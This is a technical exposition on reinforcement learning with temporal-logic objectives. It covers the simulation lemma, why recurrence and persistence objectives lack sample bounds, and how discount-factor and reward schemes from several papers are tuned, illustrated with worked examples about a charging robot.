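An agent that estimates transition probabilities from experience has a slightly wrong model of its environment. The simulation lemma, which Kearns and Singh introduced to analyze exploration, bounds how much such errors can change a discounted return. Lobel and Parr (2024) prove the tightest possible version of this bound in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*.

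Take two environments with the same states, actions and rewards, where all rewards lie between 0 and 1. Suppose that for every state and action, their next-state probabilities differ only in where an amount x of probability goes. Now run the same policy in both. We can match up the two runs so that on each step they stay together with probability at least 1 − x, which means they are still together after t steps with probability at least (1 − x)^t. They earn the same rewards while together, and rewards that differ by at most 1 per step once apart. The expected returns therefore differ by at most

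Σ γ^t (1 − (1 − x)^t) = 1/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − x)).

The older version of the lemma has γx/(1 − γ)² on the right. This is nearly the same for tiny x, but it charges the full error again on every step, even after the runs have separated. For γ = 0.99, where no return exceeds 100, the bounds are:

| x | Lobel and Parr | older bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| 0.01 | 49.7 | 99 |
| 0.1 | 90.8 | 990 |

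An agent that computes the optimal policy in its model and then uses it in the real environment loses at most twice this bound. The bound is doubled because there can be an error in the value of both the chosen policy and the policy that is optimal in the real environment.

The discounted return becomes more sensitive to small errors as γ rises. An error of x = 0.0001 can change the return by 1% of its maximum at γ = 0.99, by 9% at γ = 0.999 and by 50% at γ = 0.9999.

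### Two clamps

Littman and colleagues use an environment with two loops to show that temporal objectives can be sensitive to small changes in the environment. The environment can be pictured as a robot on a charger at the top of a stairwell. The robot holds on with one of two clamps and chooses between them at every step. The left clamp slips with probability x₁ and the right with probability x₂. If the clamp in use slips, the robot falls and never charges again.

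Littman and colleagues consider the objective G g, "always on the charger", for a robot that can rely on either of two clamps. The satisfaction probability is 1 with a clamp that never slips and 0 with a clamp that has any positive probability of slipping. If exactly one clamp is perfect, the robot has to use it. If both are perfect or both are flawed, the choice makes no difference.

Because the fall is permanent, the same is true of GF g and FG g.

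If the robot earns a reward of 1 for each step on the charger and γ = 0.99, the return is 100 with a perfect clamp and 99.99 with a clamp that slips once in a million steps. The worst case for the simulation lemma has this form. Lobel and Parr show that their bound is tight by comparing a state that earns 1 forever with one that has a small chance of leading to a state that earns nothing.

If the robot can climb back up after a fall, it charges infinitely often whichever clamp it uses, so GF g is no longer sensitive to the slip probability. FG g still is, because any positive slip probability leads to infinitely many falls. GF g remains sensitive when the robot has only a small chance of reaching the charger, as with the elevator that may never come. This holds even if the robot returns to the lobby after every charge, although FG g then fails whether or not the elevator comes.

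### Objectives that a good model can't protect

Alur and colleagues call an objective robust if a sufficiently accurate model always leads to a nearly optimal policy. More precisely, for every environment and every ε > 0 there must be a δ > 0 such that, if a model's probabilities are all within δ of the true ones, every policy optimal in the model comes within ε of the best value in the real environment. Discounted reward is robust by the simulation lemma.

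The clamps show that GF g and FG g are sensitive to small changes in the environment. Suppose the left clamp never slips and the right one slips a tenth of the time. A model in which the left clamp slips with probability one in a billion is extremely accurate, but in that model the robot eventually falls whatever it does, so all policies are equally good, including the one that always uses the right clamp.

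In Theorem 7, Alur and colleagues adapt the example so that the wrong choice is strictly better in the model. They replace the right clamp with a jump toward another charger, where the robot would be safe forever. In reality the left clamp never slips and the jump never succeeds, but in the model each has probability δ. Holding on in the model therefore fails eventually, while jumping succeeds with probability δ, so every optimal policy jumps immediately. For every positive δ, a robot following such a policy in the real environment is certain to fall, although holding on with the left clamp would have been certain to succeed. The theorem is about safety, but it also holds for recurrence and persistence because every fall is permanent here too.

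Theorem 8 extends this to step-wise reductions, which may change the environment as well as the objective. Alur and colleagues call such a reduction robust if policies close enough to optimal for the new objective always translate into nearly optimal policies for the original one. They prove that no step-wise reduction from safety to a robust objective, such as discounted reward, is itself robust:

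1. Let M be the real environment with the clamp and the jump, and M′ the slightly wrong model. They have the same states, actions and labels, so the reduction turns both into the same new task, except that some probabilities differ by up to δ.
2. Take an optimal policy for the new task built from M′. It has to translate into an optimal policy for M′, which jumps.
3. The new objective is robust. If δ is small enough, the same policy is therefore nearly optimal for the new task built from M.
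4. The reduction is robust too, so the policy has to translate into a nearly optimal one for M, which holds on. No policy does both.

For discounted reward, the elevator argument already ruled out step-wise reductions, even those that need only preserve exact optimality. Theorem 8 shows that switching to another robust objective wouldn't help either. The proof also works if each simulated step can use several real steps, up to a fixed limit. Alur and colleagues leave open what happens without a limit.

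### No bound on the number of samples

Some algorithms for discounted reward have a PAC-MDP guarantee, which means that they output at most N noticeably suboptimal policies, where N may depend on the number of states and actions, the objective, the tolerance and the allowed probability of failure, but not on the transition probabilities. Alur and colleagues prove that no PAC-MDP algorithm exists for safety objectives (Theorem 9). Their proof uses a close variant of the two clamps, and it also works with the clamps themselves.

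Suppose that only the right clamp ever slips in one world and only the left clamp ever slips in another, each with probability x. In both worlds, the best probability of satisfying the objective is 1. A policy is called good for a world if it satisfies the objective there with probability above 1/2.

1. No policy is good for both worlds. As long as nothing slips, the robot sees the same thing in each world and makes the same choices. In an infinite run it has to use at least one clamp infinitely often, and it fails in the world where that clamp slips. The two success probabilities therefore add up to at most 1.
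2. Suppose an algorithm guarantees, with probability 0.9, that at most N of its policies aren't good. Let it run for K = 2N + 1 steps, and choose x so small that (1 − x)^K is at least 0.9.
3. In the first world, with probability at least 0.8, nothing slips in those K steps and most of the K policies are good for the first world. The same holds for the second world.
4. While nothing slips, the algorithm receives identical observations in both worlds. So in a third world with two perfect clamps, it would have to produce a majority good for the first world with probability at least 0.8, and a majority good for the second with probability at least 0.8. These two events exclude each other, so their probabilities can't add up to 1.6.

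If N is a million, a slip probability of about one in 19 million is small enough for the argument. A larger N only requires a smaller x. Since falls are permanent, the conclusion also applies to GF g and FG g.

### Exactly which formulas are learnable

Yang and colleagues prove that an LTL formula has a sample bound of this kind if and only if it is finitary. A formula is finitary if there is a number H such that any two infinite label sequences with the same first H labels either both satisfy it or both violate it. "g holds now and at the next step" (H = 2) and "g within 50 steps" are finitary, but F g, G g, GF g and FG g are not.

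The negative half of this result is stronger than Theorem 9 because it covers every non-finitary formula and holds even when the learner can sample any action in any state without first reaching it.

Their proof uses what they call uncommittable sequences. After any number of steps, a different continuation can still reverse the outcome of such a sequence. The sequence with g at every step is uncommittable for both GF g and FG g. They use such a sequence to build a waiting state with two actions. At each step, one action leads to permanent success with probability p, and the other leads to permanent failure with probability p. Otherwise the agent keeps waiting. The agent doesn't know which action is which.

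With probability at least (1 − p)^N, none of N samples shows the agent leaving the waiting state, and then it can only guess. It therefore picks the wrong action with probability at least (1 − p)^N/2 in one of the two cases. To keep this below an allowed failure probability q, it needs

N ≥ ln(2q)/ln(1 − p)

samples. For q = 0.1, this is about 1,600 samples at p = 0.001 and 1.6 million at p = 0.000001. Since p can be arbitrarily small, no N is enough for all environments.

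For a finitary formula, the agent only has to plan H steps ahead. Yang and colleagues reduce this task to maximizing total reward over a fixed number of steps, a problem that already has algorithms with sample bounds.

Prior knowledge can restore a bound for other formulas. Suppose the robot knows that any clamp that can slip does so with probability at least 0.001. After 4,603 tries without a slip, it can be 99% confident that a clamp never slips. Several algorithms have guarantees that depend on the smallest positive transition probability, or on how quickly the environment settles into its long-run behavior, but Palasamudram and colleagues point out that the agent usually doesn't know these quantities. An algorithm can also return a policy together with its own error bound, though Yang and colleagues note that this bound may be 1, which gives no information about the policy.

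### Unlearnable objectives and inexpressible ones

Discounted reward is learnable and recurrence is not, but this alone does not prove that discounted reward cannot express recurrence. The clamps are a counterexample to that inference. With a reward of 1 for each step on the charger, the optimal policy is always to use the clamp with the lower slip probability. This is the right choice if one clamp is perfect. If both are flawed, every policy satisfies the objective with probability 0, so every policy is optimal for it. In this family of environments, a discounted reward with any fixed γ therefore has the right optimal policies for all slip probabilities, even though the objective has no sample bound.

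The two facts are compatible because learning algorithms only find nearly optimal policies. A robot that uses the perfect clamp for 1,000 steps and a flawed one forever after gets almost the highest possible return, but it satisfies the objective with probability 0.

An objective can also be learnable without being expressible as a discounted Markov reward. Suppose the robot with the dock and the floor starts on the floor, and its objective is to be on the floor after one step and docked after two. This objective is finitary, so it is learnable. The best policy waits once and then heads for the dock, succeeding with probability 0.9. But any discounted Markov reward has a memoryless deterministic optimal policy, and no such policy succeeds with probability above 0.09. A reward machine would supply the missing memory.

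The two problems are separate. If the agent knows every transition probability exactly, the learning problem disappears, since known algorithms can then compute an optimal policy for GF g. But by Theorem 1 of Alur and colleagues, a discounted reward fixed in advance still makes the robot jump across the stairwell when the elevator is slow enough.

Unlearnability rules out a translation with a usable error margin. If policies within some known distance of the best return always came within ε of the best satisfaction probability, an agent could run a PAC-MDP algorithm for the reward and obtain a sample bound for the objective. Alur and colleagues point out that Theorem 8 does not follow from this argument, because a robust reduction may have a margin that depends on the unknown probabilities.

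Yang and colleagues (2023) also show that an objective can be learnable without being uniformly continuous. The jump in an objective's score from 0 to 1 therefore suggests, but does not prove, that the objective is unlearnable. A proof requires an argument like the one with the two worlds.

### Operators that expire

If the trouble comes from demands that last forever, a designer could change the objective so that they expire. Littman and colleagues do this with geometric linear temporal logic (GLTL), in which each temporal operator has a fixed probability of expiring on each step. "Always g" requires g to hold until the operator expires, and "eventually g" requires g to happen before it does. A small machine runs alongside the environment and accepts, rejects or continues on each step, and the agent gets a reward of 1 if the machine accepts.

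For a single operator, this works as intended. If "always" expires with probability μ per step, a robot whose clamp slips with probability x succeeds with probability

μ/(μ + x − μx).

With μ = 0.01, this value is 1 for a perfect clamp and 0.99 for one that slips once in 10,000 steps, so small errors no longer matter much. The formula is the discounted return at γ = 1 − μ, divided by its maximum.

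Nested operators behave less well. Let "always" expire with probability a and "eventually" with probability b. Applying the construction rules of Littman and colleagues to "always eventually g" gives a machine with only one undecided state:

- If g holds, it accepts with probability a and otherwise continues.
- If g doesn't hold, it rejects with probability b. If it doesn't reject, it accepts with probability a and otherwise continues.

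Write n_k for the number of steps without g among the first k. The probability of acceptance for a given run is

Σ a(1 − a)^(k−1) (1 − b)^(n_k), summed over k ≥ 1.

So the score now depends on how many steps without g occur before a random stopping time, rather than on whether the run visits g infinitely often. With a = 0.001 and b = 0.01, a run that visits g on every tenth step forever scores 0.099, and a run that never visits g scores 0.090. A run that stays in g for 10,000 steps and then never returns scores 0.99996.

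The patrol and the jump show that no choice of a and b fixes this. The patrol charges on every tenth step, so n_k is at least 0.9k and each term contains a factor of at most (1 − b)^(0.9k). The jump lands at the charger half the time and otherwise never charges, so its average factor is (1 + (1 − b)^k)/2. This is at least (1 − b)^(k/2), because the average of two numbers is never below the square root of their product. The jump therefore scores higher for every a and b, as it did under a plain reward of 1 per visit.

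"Eventually always g" loses its original meaning just as much. The machine now accepts with probability a on each step with g, and if it doesn't accept, it rejects with probability b whatever the label. With a = 0.01 and b = 0.0001, a run with g at every step is accepted with probability 0.990, and a run with g at every second step is accepted with probability 0.981, though the second violates FG g. Each time g is false, a new "always" begins with a new random duration, and one very short duration is enough for the run to be accepted.

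Yang and colleagues prove in their 2023 paper that GLTL is learnable. The tradeoff is that nested formulas no longer mean what they appear to mean.

### Discounting the logic itself

In *Policy Synthesis and Reinforcement Learning for Discounted LTL* (2023), Alur, Bastani and colleagues criticize GLTL for the unclear meaning of its nested operators. They study a logic that scores each run between 0 and 1 without randomness. If g first holds at step n, "eventually g" scores λ^n, where λ is the operator's discount factor. If g first fails at step n, "always g" scores 1 − λ^n. An agent therefore scores higher when it succeeds earlier or fails later.

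Under this logic, a run's score for "eventually always g" is the score of its best unbroken block of g, where a block that starts at step n and lasts m steps scores λ₁^n (1 − λ₂^m). The score for "always eventually g" is 1 minus the highest value of the same formula over the gaps without g, so it depends on the run's worst gap, with early gaps weighted more.

This comes closer to expressing recurrence than a reward per visit does. Let both factors be 0.99, and start counting after the robot's first move. The patrol begins with a gap of nine steps and scores 0.99^9 = 0.91, while the jump scores 0.5, so the patrol correctly ranks higher. But if the patrol visits only on every hundredth step, its score falls to 0.37 and the jump ranks higher again. A run that charges for 1,000 steps and then never again scores 0.99996, more than either patrol.

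The results for persistence improve in the same limited way. A pendulum that drops on the first step and then stays up forever scores 0.99, while one that drops on every hundredth step scores 0.63. The right controller therefore scores higher, which it didn't under a reward of 1 per upright step. If the drops come every 460 steps, the wrong controller scores higher again.

Alur, Bastani and colleagues compare four kinds of objective in a table. The second column gives the memory an optimal policy may need in a finite environment, and the third concerns computing an optimal policy when all probabilities are known.

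| Objective | Memory | Algorithm for a known environment | PAC learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discounted reward machine | finite | exists | exists |
| LTL | finite | exists | impossible |
| Discounted LTL | infinite | open | exists |
| Discounted LTL with one shared λ | finite | exists | exists |

The learning result in the third row relies on an effective horizon, as learning with discounted reward does. The agent plans only that far ahead and remembers every label up to that point.

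The agent needs infinite memory because it must balance goals that are discounted at different rates. In the paper's example, the agent waits a random number k of steps in a first state, stays in a second state for as long as it chooses, and then moves to a third. The formula's value is the smaller of two scores, one that rewards a long, early stay in the second state and one that rewards reaching the third state early. With λ₁ = 0.9 and λ₂ = 0.99, the best stay in the second state is about 74 steps if k = 1, 127 if k = 10 and 475 if k = 50. It keeps growing with k, so the agent has to remember k exactly, however large it is.

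In a finite environment, a reward machine always has an optimal policy with finite memory, so no reward machine can express this objective. The objective is still learnable, so adding memory to the reward doesn't make every learnable objective expressible.

If all operators in a discounted LTL formula share one λ, Alur and colleagues construct a reward machine whose discounted return exactly equals the score of every run. A designer can then use any standard algorithm. But the continuity proof still applies, so in some environment the optimal policy violates recurrence even though another policy would achieve it. Unlike standard LTL, discounted LTL depends on timing, since a long enough gap or delay always counts as failure.

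### Objectives over finite runs

Many agents train in episodes that end after a limited number of steps, so a designer can interpret temporal formulas over finite runs instead of infinite ones. Adalat and Belardinelli (2025) use finite runs for this reason in *Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring*. They score each formula between 0 and 1 throughout an episode, which gives the agent credit for partial progress. In *Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems*, Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli (2026) consider several agents with separate objectives and a fixed maximum number of steps. For each objective, an automaton reads the labels and accepts or rejects at the end of the episode. With a reward of 1 for acceptance, the expected reward equals the probability of satisfying the objective.

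Discounting does no harm if all episodes have the same length, because it multiplies every final reward by the same factor. But if an episode can end early, a likely success early on can outrank a certain success later, as it did with the elevator.

Small errors in the model are also less dangerous. A robot whose clamp slips once in 10,000 steps survives an episode of 1,000 steps with probability 0.90. A small change in the slip rate changes that probability only slightly.

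The drawback of using finite runs is that recurrence and persistence become the same objective. Alur and colleagues note that on a finite run, GF g and FG g both mean that g holds at the end. Because no steps follow the last one, "eventually g" and "always g" both require g there, regardless of what happened earlier. In a 1,000-step episode, a robot that docks at its charger only on the last step satisfies both formulas, while one that charges on every tenth step but is away when the episode ends satisfies neither.

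A designer can get closer to the original intention by setting a maximum gap between visits, for example "dock at least once in every 50 steps, up to step 1,000". This objective is finitary, so it is learnable, and a reward machine can express it. But a robot whose patrol passes the charger every 60 steps fails it while satisfying GF g. To choose the maximum gap well, the designer must know roughly how long trips take in that environment.

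## Choosing the discount factor to fit the environment

The elevator argument applies to a designer who fixes the reward and the discount factor before knowing the transition probabilities. A designer who can choose γ afterwards can use one of several published schemes. In any given finite environment, these schemes make reward-optimal behaviour optimal for recurrence and persistence, provided that one or two parameters are close enough to 1. How close they must be depends on the transition probabilities, which the learner is supposed to discover.

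### Blackwell's theorem

Raising γ can change which policy is optimal, but in a finite environment this happens only finitely many times. David Blackwell proved that for any fixed finite environment and Markov reward, some memoryless policy is optimal for every γ above a threshold below 1. Such a policy is called Blackwell-optimal. This holds because a finite environment has finitely many memoryless deterministic policies, and the expected return of each is a ratio of two polynomials in γ. Two such functions either coincide or cross finitely often, so the same policy remains optimal for every γ above the last crossing.

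In the elevator environment with p = 0.9 and h = 0.001, and a reward of 1 per step at the charger, the curves for jumping and waiting cross once, at the γ of about 0.99989 calculated earlier. A bound that covers all environments of a given size is far more cautious. Hahn, Perez and colleagues, in *Faithful and Effective Reward Schemes for Model-Free Reinforcement Learning of Omega-Regular Objectives*, quote one for environments with n states whose transition probabilities are fractions with numerators and denominators of at most M. The threshold is then at most

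1 − 1 / ( (n!)² · 2^(2n+3) · M^(2n²) ).

With n = 4 and M = 1,000, as in the elevator environment, this differs from 1 by about 10^(−102).

Blackwell's theorem doesn't help if the reward is wrong. With a reward of 1 per visit, a Blackwell-optimal policy maximises the long-run frequency of visits, so the robot still prefers the risky jump to the slow patrol. Waiting for the elevator is the better choice at high γ only because the robot charges on every step once it has arrived, which makes the long-run frequency equal to the probability of success.

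### Ending the run at a visit

Hahn and colleagues also propose a fix in the 2018 paper where they showed that the Rabin reward fails. They take the product of the environment and a Büchi automaton, add a state t that the agent can never leave, and make reaching t the agent's only objective. Whenever the agent makes an accepting transition, which for GF g means visiting g, it moves to t with probability 1 − ζ and otherwise continues as usual.

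Let N be the number of accepting transitions that a run would contain if nothing ever stopped it. The run avoids t only if it survives all N of them, which has probability ζ^N, or 0 if N is infinite. A policy therefore reaches t with probability

1 − E[ζ^N].

This discounts visits but not time. A run with infinitely many visits contributes 1 to the value, however far apart the visits are. The patrol scores 1 and the jump scores 0.5 for every ζ between 0 and 1. In the elevator environment, waiting scores 1 for every positive h, and 0 if the elevator is broken.

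As with eventual discounting, the continuity proof doesn't apply to this score, because a late first visit counts as much as an early one.

Persistence works the same way, except that the Büchi automaton has to guess when g will begin to hold forever. The agent makes this guess as an extra action and can't take it back. Every later step with g is an accepting transition, and after the first step without g there are no more. Take the careful and wobbly pendulum controllers from earlier, which achieve persistence with probabilities 0.95 and 0.9. A failed run of the careful one contains no accepting transitions. A failed run of the wobbly one drops the pendulum on every hundredth step, so it contains at most 99, and the scores are

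careful: 0.95

wobbly: 0.9 + 0.1 · (1 − ζ^99).

The careful controller wins if ζ is above about 0.993. Under a reward of 1 per upright step, it lost at every γ.

### How close to 1 ζ has to be

The remaining error comes from failed runs. A run with N visits and then no more deserves 0 but scores 1 − ζ^N. Suppose one policy visits the charger 40 times and then never again, while another has a 0.5 chance of visiting forever and otherwise never visits. The second is better for GF g, but it has the higher score only if

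1 − ζ^40 < 0.5,

which requires ζ to be above about 0.983. The table gives the threshold for other numbers of visits and other chances of success.

| Visits before the certain failure | Rival succeeds with probability 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.99 |
| 40 | 0.983 | 0.9974 | 0.99975 |
| 1,000 | 0.9993 | 0.99989 | 0.99999 |

Hahn and colleagues prove that a suitable ζ exists for every finite environment, and that it is enough to have

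(1 − ζ) · f_max < δ.

Both f_max and δ refer to memoryless deterministic policies on the product. Under such a policy, a run eventually enters a set of states that it never leaves and keeps revisiting. Let f be the expected number of accepting transitions before the run enters this set. f_max is the largest value of f over all such policies and starting states, and δ is the gap in satisfaction probability between an optimal policy and the best suboptimal one.

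The proof compares each policy's score with its satisfaction probability. The score is never lower, because successful runs score 1 and failed runs score at least 0. It exceeds the satisfaction probability by at most (1 − ζ) · f, because 1 − ζ^k is at most k(1 − ζ). If the condition holds, a suboptimal policy therefore gains less than δ from its failed runs, so its score stays below the best policy's. In the 40-visit example, f_max is 40 and δ is 0.5, so the condition requires ζ above 0.9875, which is slightly higher than necessary.

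If some policy satisfies the objective with probability 1, any ζ works. The score 1 − E[ζ^N] equals 1 only if N is infinite with probability 1, so every policy with the highest score succeeds almost surely. This holds even for ζ = 0.5, but a policy that fails after 40 visits then scores only about 10^(−12) less than a perfect policy, a difference too small for a learner with ordinary rounding and sampling errors to detect. Hahn and colleagues advise that a high ζ may be needed in practice even where the theorem allows any value.

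When success is uncertain, no single ζ works for all transition probabilities, even with a handful of states. Suppose the robot can use a worn charger, which breaks for good with probability x after each charge, or jump towards a reliable one and land there half the time. For any positive x the worn charger eventually breaks, so the robot should jump. The worn charger's score is

1 − xζ/(1 − (1 − x)ζ),

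and it is below 0.5 only if ζ > 1/(1 + x). For x = 0.001, this means ζ above 0.999. Whatever ζ the designer picks, a charger that wears out slowly enough will lure the robot away from its only chance of success.

### Two discount factors

Reaching t can take a long time. With ζ = 0.9875, a run makes 80 visits on average before it gets there, and until then the learner receives no reward at all. Bozkurt, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Control Synthesis from Linear Temporal Logic Specifications using Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, reward every visit instead and use two discount factors:

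- In an accepting state, the agent earns 1 − γ_B, and the scheme multiplies all later rewards by γ_B.
- In any other state, the agent earns nothing, and the scheme multiplies all later rewards by γ.

Every return lies between 0 and 1. A run that stays in accepting states forever earns (1 − γ_B)(1 + γ_B + γ_B² + …) = 1. A failed run with N visits to accepting states earns at most 1 − γ_B^N, so γ_B plays the same role as ζ.

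The other factor introduces a second error, because it also discounts the time between visits. A run that begins with a visit and then returns on every n-th step has a return of

(1 − γ_B)/(1 − γ_B γ^(n−1)),

which, for factors close to 1, is approximately

1 / ( 1 + (n − 1) · (1 − γ)/(1 − γ_B) ).

If the two factors are equal, this is about 1/n, the frequency of visits, and the scheme is just the naive reward again. Keeping 1 − γ at a tenth of 1 − γ_B isn't enough either. A patrol with a visit on every twentieth step then scores about 0.34 however close both factors are to 1, so the robot still prefers a jump that succeeds half the time. To fix this for every n, the ratio itself has to shrink to zero:

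(1 − γ)/(1 − γ_B) → 0 as γ → 1.

One way to arrange this is to set 1 − γ = (1 − γ_B)², which pairs γ_B = 0.99 with γ = 0.9999.

Under this condition, Bozkurt and colleagues prove that the expected return of every memoryless policy on the product converges to its satisfaction probability as γ approaches 1. The proof bounds the two errors separately. On successful runs, the expected wait for the first recurring visit and the expected gap between later ones are fixed for a given policy, so the loss from discounting time disappears in the limit. On failed runs, the expected time until the run becomes trapped is also fixed, so the reward collected on these runs disappears as γ_B approaches 1.

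A threshold for γ exists because there are only finitely many memoryless deterministic policies. Let d be the smallest positive difference between the satisfaction probabilities of any two of them. Once every policy's return is within d/2 of its satisfaction probability, no suboptimal policy can have a higher return than an optimal one. The theorem guarantees this for γ close enough to 1, but calculating how close requires knowing d and the expected times above.

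Bozkurt and colleagues describe their method as suitable for a completely unknown environment, where the learner doesn't even know which transitions are possible. The learning algorithm indeed needs no such knowledge once it has the two factors. The person who sets them does. In their case studies they use γ_B = 0.99 and γ = 0.99999, and it is easy to find environments where this pair gives the wrong answer:

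- A run with 69 visits and then no more outranks a 0.5 chance of visiting forever.
- A jump that succeeds half the time outranks a certain patrol if the visits are about 1,000 steps apart.
- A jump that succeeds with probability 0.9 outranks a working elevator if the average wait is above about 11,100 steps.

The last two failures occur even though some policy succeeds with certainty. In such environments the random stop works with any ζ, but here γ must still be high enough for the environment's time scale.

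### Discount whenever a reward arrives

*Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning with Omega-Regular Objectives* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2020) gets frequent rewards with only one parameter. It first keeps the random stop but gives a reward of 1 at every accepting transition, whether or not the run ends there. Each accepting transition ends the run with probability 1 − ζ, so the probability of reaching t is 1 − ζ times the expected number of accepting transitions taken. Since 1 − ζ is constant, the expected total reward ranks policies exactly as the probability of reaching t does.

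They then remove the stop. The first accepting transition earns 1, the next earns ζ, the next ζ², and so on, with no discount for the steps in between. A run with N accepting transitions earns

1 + ζ + … + ζ^(N−1) = (1 − ζ^N)/(1 − ζ),

or 1/(1 − ζ) if N is infinite. The weight ζ^i is the probability that the run would have survived i accepting transitions. (The note misprints this probability as (1 − ζ)^i, and the longer paper by Hahn and colleagues corrects it.) The eventual discounting of Voloshin and colleagues uses the same formula with γ in place of ζ. All these versions inherit the threshold for ζ, since they differ from the original score only by a constant factor.

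Standard Q-learning also needs an ordinary discount factor γ below 1. Hahn and colleagues point out that adding one turns their scheme into the scheme of Bozkurt and colleagues, with γ_B = ζγ. The designer first chooses ζ to make the reward express the objective, then moves γ close to 1 so that discounting time does little harm. The second step is a proper use of Blackwell's theorem. Hahn and colleagues quote a result that if every policy has a finite expected total reward, a Blackwell-optimal policy maximises that total. The reward under ζ meets this condition because its total never exceeds 1/(1 − ζ), whereas a plain reward of 1 per visit has an infinite expected total for any policy that succeeds with positive probability.

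### One factor and a random stop

A scheme with two discount factors might seem to lie outside the impossibility theorem, which concerns a single γ. But Theorem 4 of Alur and colleagues converts any state-dependent discounting into ordinary discounting in a slightly modified environment. Let γ(s) be the discount factor in state s and γ_max the largest of these factors. Add a state in which the agent stays forever and earns nothing. On every step from s, the run moves there with probability

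1 − γ(s)/γ_max,

and otherwise continues as before. Discount everything at the single rate γ_max.

The run now survives each step with probability γ(s)/γ_max, and later rewards count only if it does. Ordinary discounting also multiplies those rewards by γ_max, so the step scales their expected weight by γ(s), as in the original scheme. If the agent earns a reward only on completing a transition, that reward must be multiplied by γ_max/γ(s) to make up for the runs that stop during the step. The construction is a step-wise reduction because it never uses the real transition probabilities.

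For γ_B = 0.99 and γ = 0.99999, the run stops with a probability of just under 1% in each accepting state and never stops elsewhere. Bozkurt and colleagues' scheme is therefore equivalent to Hahn and colleagues' random stop with ζ = γ_B/γ, combined with an ordinary discount factor γ. If both factors are fixed in advance, the scheme cannot work for every elevator, because the earlier argument rules this out for any step-wise reduction to discounted reward. Bozkurt and colleagues' limit theorem is consistent with this because it lets the factors depend on the elevator.

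### Leaving out the discount on time

Setting γ = 1 outside the accepting states would remove every failure caused by long waits. Xuan and Wang note that several later papers do this with the two-discount scheme. The returns are then correct for a suitable γ_B but harder to compute.

The Bellman equation no longer has a unique solution, as in Chang and Bansal's algorithm when the elevator is broken. At the bottom of the stairwell, the equation becomes v = v, which any value satisfies. The correct value is 0, but v = 1 makes a jump look safe even if it usually fails. To pick out the correct solution, Xuan and Wang cite the condition that every state in a non-accepting region that the run never leaves must have value 0.

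They prove that repeated substitution finds this solution if all the estimates start at 0, because the estimates in those regions then never change. Let ε be the smallest positive transition probability and let m be the number of other non-accepting states. Every m + 1 rounds, the guaranteed error shrinks at least by the factor

1 − (1 − γ_B) · ε^m.

For γ_B = 0.99, ε = 0.1 and m = 3, halving it takes about 277,000 rounds. Actual convergence may be much faster, but the bound again depends on the transition probabilities. The theorem also assumes a fixed policy and known probabilities.

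A learner that estimates values from samples has a worse problem at γ = 1, where an overestimate can become permanent. Hahn and colleagues give an example with ζ = 0.5 in which the agent chooses between two actions in its starting state. Action a is an accepting transition that may also lead to a dead end, and action b does nothing. The true value of the starting state is below 3/4. If the first few tries of a happen to reach t, the estimate for a rises towards 1. Trying b then raises the estimate for b towards the same number, because b leads back to the starting state. The estimate for b can never fall again, because each update averages it with the higher of the two estimates, which is at least as large. Later unsuccessful tries of a correct the estimate for a but not the one for b.

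With γ below 1, each try of b multiplies the best estimate by γ before averaging, so an inflated value slowly decays. The learning rate therefore has to be small relative to 1 − γ. Hahn and colleagues express this as an order of limits: Q-learning gives the right answer if the learning rate goes to 0 first and γ then goes to 1, but not if the order is reversed.

### Explicit values for the parameters

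Shao and Kwiatkowska (2023), in *Sample Efficient Model-free Reinforcement Learning from LTL Specifications with Optimality Guarantees*, complain that earlier papers mostly prove that good parameters exist without explaining how to choose them. Their scheme counts visits to accepting states and bases the reward on the count, up to a maximum reward of U. It discounts later rewards by a factor of 1 − R after a reward of R, and by γ in other states. If the reward is always U, this is the scheme of Bozkurt and colleagues with γ_B = 1 − U.

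They recommend

U = 1/C and γ = 1 − 1/(C · n + D),

where C is the expected number of accepting visits before a failing run becomes trapped, D is the expected number of non-accepting states on the way to permanent success, and n is the expected number of steps between visits after that. The appendix adds that this "generally suffices" if the best policy's satisfaction probability is about 0.5 above that of any suboptimal policy.

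These values are useful starting points, but they don't guarantee optimality. In the paper's example, an agent has to reach a goal region and stay there. One route passes through nine goal states and then reaches a dead end. The other starts at a gate that lets the agent through with probability 0.8, and then the agent can reach a goal state and stay there forever. Shao and Kwiatkowska calculate that U = 0.1 and γ = 0.95 are sufficient. But with a constant reward of 0.1, which their theorem allows, the dead-end route returns about 0.55. The correct route passes through ten states without a reward, so its return is at most 0.8 · 0.95^10, or about 0.48. At γ = 0.99, the value they use in their experiments, the correct route has the higher return, about 0.72 compared with 0.60. It also has the higher return at γ = 0.95 if the reward grows with the number of visits, as it does in those experiments,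 because the dead-end route then earns only the small early rewards.

If C and D are unknown, Shao and Kwiatkowska suggest replacing both with |S|/p_min, where |S| is the number of states and p_min is the smallest positive transition probability. That value is too low for environments in which progress can be lost. Suppose the robot must cross ten charging stations in a row before it reaches a dead end, and at each one it either moves on or returns to the first, with equal probability. To reach the dead end, it must move on ten times in a row, which takes 2,046 steps on average, while |S|/p_min is only 22. With U = 1/22 and no discount on time, this policy scores about 0.99 even though the robot eventually reaches the dead end. Replacing C and D with |S|/p_min^|S| is safe, because from any state the run has a chance of at least p_min^|S| of becoming trapped within |S| steps. However, this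 bound grows exponentially with the number of states.

Shao's thesis, *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees*, repeats the recommended values and the |S|/p_min bound, and adds the explicit assumption that the environment has finitely many states and actions. Without that assumption, a threshold below 1 may not exist. For example, suppose the robot can either take a jump that succeeds half the time or choose from infinitely many chargers, where the k-th works exactly k times. For every ζ below 1, some charger scores above 0.5.

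### How much the designer has to know

A designer who knows the number of states and the smallest positive probability can choose ζ so that the resulting policy is close to the best. The proof for the random stop implies that a memoryless policy with the highest score has a satisfaction probability within (1 − ζ) · f_max of the best, and f_max is at most the exponential bound above. A designer who accepts a loss of 0.01 in satisfaction probability can calculate a safe ζ from these bounds, although for 11 states and p_min = 0.5 it differs from 1 by less than one part in a million.

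Exact optimality requires more, because the gap δ can be arbitrarily small. Suppose one route leads to a permanent charger with probability 0.5 and otherwise to no charger. A second route gives a single charge, then leads to a permanent charger with probability 0.4999. All the probabilities are close to one half, but the extra charge makes the second route score higher unless ζ is above 0.9998.

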